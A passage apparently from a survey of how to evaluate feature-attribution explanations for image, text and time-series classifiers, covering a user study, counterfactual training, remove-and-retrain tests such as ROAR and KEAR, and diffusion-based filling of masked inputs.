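The study had 39 adult participants. Each trial showed a photograph between two maps, one from the original method and one from the version with inlier scores, with the sides chosen at random. Each of the three method pairs had ten images. Participants answered ten questions by picking one of the maps. The questions covered explanation quality, satisfaction, trust, curiosity and understanding. For example, participants chose which map highlighted more accurate details and which gave more confidence in the AI system.

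Participants preferred the new version on every scale for all three pairs. For explanation quality, Cohen's $d$ (here the average preference divided by its standard deviation across participants) was 2.37 for RISE+, 1.91 for OCCLUSION+ and 0.49 for LIME+. The first two are very large by the standards of psychology.

The researchers drew the ten images at random from those in which the two maps visibly differed, so the results don't show how often the difference matters. The significance tests also treat the participants as the sample, so they support the claim that other people would prefer the same maps for the same ten photographs. They don't show that the preference would hold for other photographs, and adding participants wouldn't change that.

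Participants could see the object but not the classifier's computation, so someone who judges a map of a dog photograph to be accurate is probably judging whether it covers the dog. People strongly preferred OCCLUSION+, for example, even though its Deletion score was worse in three of the four comparisons and its WIoSR was lower in all four. User ratings are a reasonable way to find out whether an explanation is clear or persuasive, but an explanation that persuades people of something false about the model would also be rated highly.

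### Training the model to accept masked inputs

The detector is unnecessary if masked inputs are ordinary for the model. Hase and colleagues proposed this approach for text in the same year, using two scores that resemble insertion and deletion. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's confidence when only the words selected by an explanation remain, averaged over keeping 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words; smaller is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those words are removed, leaving 95, 90, 80 or 50% of the text; larger is better.

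Hase and colleagues change the model because, they argue, people expect a score to reflect only what the model learned from its data, and on unfamiliar inputs the score doesn't. The usual reason, from Hooker and colleagues in 2019, is that one can't tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the input was unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues reply that for a particular trained model the cause is unambiguous, since replacing the words changed the output.

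Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a randomly masked copy of each text to the training batches. They also compared ways of removing words from a trained model's input, such as deleting them, replacing them with a special token, zeroing their internal representations, or excluding them from attention. Some of these produced less unfamiliar inputs than others, but the choice of method mattered much less than the training did.

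The altered copies used in training still don't fully match the test inputs. They keep 5 to 50% of the words, as the Sufficiency test does, but three of the four Comprehensiveness settings keep 80% or more. Training also removes words at random, while the tests use an explanation to choose which words to remove, so the model may never have seen a review missing exactly its emotional words.

Once Hase and colleagues had a score they trusted, they searched for explanations that maximise it. They tested several methods on two language models and six datasets, giving each the same computing budget. Only their own search procedure consistently beat a random search, and LIME and Integrated Gradients were among the methods that didn't. Their procedure improved on the next best method by up to 5.4 points in Sufficiency and 17 points in Comprehensiveness. But a search that tries many word sets and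 keeps the one with the best score is directly optimising the measure used to judge it. Its better results show how much the score can be improved, and we need some other reason to think that its explanations are more faithful.

### Removing features and retraining

In ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), Hooker and colleagues computed attributions for every image in a dataset, deleted the highest-scoring pixels from both the training and test images, and trained a new network on the result. A sharp drop in accuracy means the deleted pixels were informative. Because the new network is trained on images with deleted pixels, such images are no longer outside its training distribution. Many popular attribution methods identified informative pixels no better than random selection.

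Later work questioned the test instead. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) points out that the accuracy a retrained network can reach depends on how much information about the class survives in the altered images. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) shows that accuracy may not fall at all unless ROAR deletes every pixel in which the classes differ. For example, if two classes differ in two pixels, deleting one of them does not lower accuracy. But if we describe the same images in rotated coordinates, with the whole difference along one axis, a network retrained without that coordinate can no longer tell the classes apart.

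Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) found a more specific fault in ROAR in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, presented at AAAI in January 2026. ROAR deletes the pixels with the highest scores first, so those with strongly negative scores stay. Suppose a shape appears in 100 images, 60 of class P, where it counts as evidence for the class, and 40 of class Q, where it counts as evidence against it. ROAR deletes the shape from the 60 and leaves it in the 40. Before the deletion, an image containing the shape had a 40% chance of being class Q. Afterwards, every image that still contains it is class Q, and the retrained network can exploit this.

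Their remedy, KEAR, keeps the highest-scoring pixels and deletes the rest. High accuracy after retraining then suggests that the attribution is good. A faster version, KAFT-C, adjusts only the last layer of the explained network instead of training a new one. It uses a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the epochs, so it takes about a hundredth of the computation.

The table gives the accuracy in percent with 90% of the pixels deleted, for Integrated Gradients and for random deletion.

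| Dataset | Random, full retraining | ROAR | KEAR | Random, last layer only | KAFT-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 78.6 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 32.9 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 79.5 | 83.9 | 19.1 | 31.6 |
| STL10 | 60.2 | 60.7 | 72.0 | 15.3 | 36.3 |

Integrated Gradients fails on all three datasets under ROAR, where lower is better, but it beats random deletion on all of them under the other two schemes, by a wide margin for digits.

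In the MNIST row, though, keeping the bottom tenth of the pixels gives 97.0% accuracy, close to the 99.0% from the top tenth and well above the 78.6% from a random tenth. Cai and colleagues explain the 97.0% by the negative pixels that remain. The pattern of removed pixels may also reveal the digit, since the explanation depends on which digit the network recognised. An explainer could get a near-perfect KEAR score without explaining anything by keeping the top-left corner for every 0, the next square for every 1, and so on.

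The running example shows a further problem with retraining. Suppose the true label is $x_1$, so that model A is always right and model B, which uses only $x_2$, is right 98% of the time. If we delete $x_2$ and retrain, accuracy is 100%, and if we delete $x_1$ instead, it is 98%. Under both ROAR and KEAR, $x_1$ therefore counts as the more important feature for model B, even though model B doesn't use it. The retrained network can learn from any feature left in the data, so both schemes evaluate the explanation against the data rather than the original model.

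KAFT-C gets this case right. If model B's internal layers pass on only $x_2$, keeping $x_2$ and adjusting the last layer gives 98%, while keeping $x_1$ gives 50%, because the last layer receives a constant. This seems to me a better argument for the scheme than the one Cai and colleagues rely on most, that its rankings agree with theory. They expected Integrated Gradients to beat plain gradients, and they count that result as evidence for KAFT-C. But Integrated Gradients may have an advantage because it measures each pixel against the same blank value that the test uses to delete pixels.

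The theory didn't hold for a SwinT, a transformer trained on ImageNet, where Integrated Gradients did about as well as random deletion. A version that also averages over noisy copies of the image did much better. Cai and colleagues suggest that contributions may cancel along the straight path from the blank image to the input. For instance, with $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)^2$, Integrated Gradients gives both features zero at $(1,1)$ because both partial derivatives are zero along the whole path.

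In a complementary test, which deletes the pixels with the largest scores of either sign, Integrated Gradients reduced MNIST accuracy to 11.35%. This is the share of ones in the standard test set, so the adjusted network was presumably predicting "1" for every image. On CIFAR-10, none of the three gradient methods did better than random in the same test at 90% deletion. All of these experiments concern gradient-based attributions, so they don't show how RISE+, OCCLUSION+ or filtered Shapley values would perform.

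### Filling the gaps realistically

Zhu and colleagues leave the explained network unchanged and instead make the test images more realistic. Their method, FUD, keeps the pixels that an attribution ranks highest, replaces the rest with noise, and uses a diffusion model to turn the noise into plausible content. If the explained network gives a confident output on the resulting image, this counts in favour of the attribution. The diffusion model might restore a removed object, such as a dog, so a further term uses the explained network's gradient to push the new content away from the explained class.

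The filled images were harder for the detector to recognise as artificial. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.69 for the ResNet-50 and from 0.88 to 0.65 for the vision transformer. The curves also became more regular, with Kendall's $\tau$ for Integrated Gradients rising from 0.22 to 0.69 on the ResNet-50. Filling takes a few seconds per image, whereas painting pixels black is almost instant.

A regular curve doesn't necessarily mean the ranking is accurate, because the extra term could make the output fall steadily for any ranking, including a random one. The term works against the explained class and can change more of the image as more pixels go missing. Zhu and colleagues also report high image quality, with an SSIM of 0.95 when half the pixels were missing under Integrated Gradients. SSIM measures similarity to a reference image and is 1 for an exact copy. If the reference is the original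 photograph, the filling has restored most of what the test was supposed to remove. That is plausible for scattered pixels, which can be guessed from their neighbours.

The running example has the same difficulty. If we keep $x_2=1$ and fill in $x_1$ realistically, without the extra term, $x_1$ is 1 in 98% of cases. Model A then outputs 0.98 on average, compared with 1 if we keep $x_1$, so the test barely separates the feature the model uses from the one it ignores.

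For time series, Zheng and colleagues measured realism separately from the attribution. Their explainer, TimeX++, selects the time points to keep and trains a generator to produce the rest. On the synthetic SeqComb-UV data, the generated series had a log density of −58, well above that of series filled in with zeros or with values from the data. Their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original data was 0.06, against 0.40 for zeros and 0.50 for values from the data (lower is better). On maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), where lower is also better, values from the data scored 0.009 and the generated series 0.078. On the other three synthetic datasets, the generated series were the best on all three measures.

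The generator's training penalizes a KL divergence, so its good result on that measure is partly due to the training objective, much as with Deletion+. None of these distances measures whether the selected time points are correct.

In tests on real recordings, the values used to fill masked time points can change an explanation's score considerably. Zheng and colleagues masked the tenth of time points that each explainer ranked highest and measured how well the classifier still performed, where a lower score favours the explanation. Dynamask, an older method, scored 0.82 on epilepsy recordings when the masked points were filled with averages and 0.36 when they were filled with zeros. The choice of fill values changed which of three explainers came first on three of the five datasets, although many of the differences are within the reported spread.

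A more informative experiment removed the penalty on unrealistic series and compared the explanations with time points marked in advance as important. Explanations were scored by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every marked point ranks above all the others. Without the penalty, the score fell from 0.89 to 0.83 on the synthetic FreqShapes data, from 0.76 to 0.75 on SeqComb-MV, and from 0.66 to 0.64 on heart recordings. Because the marked points are the standard, these scores don't depend on a detector of unrealistic inputs. This comparison assumes, however, that the classifier relies on the marked points, which a classifier that had learned a shortcut would not.
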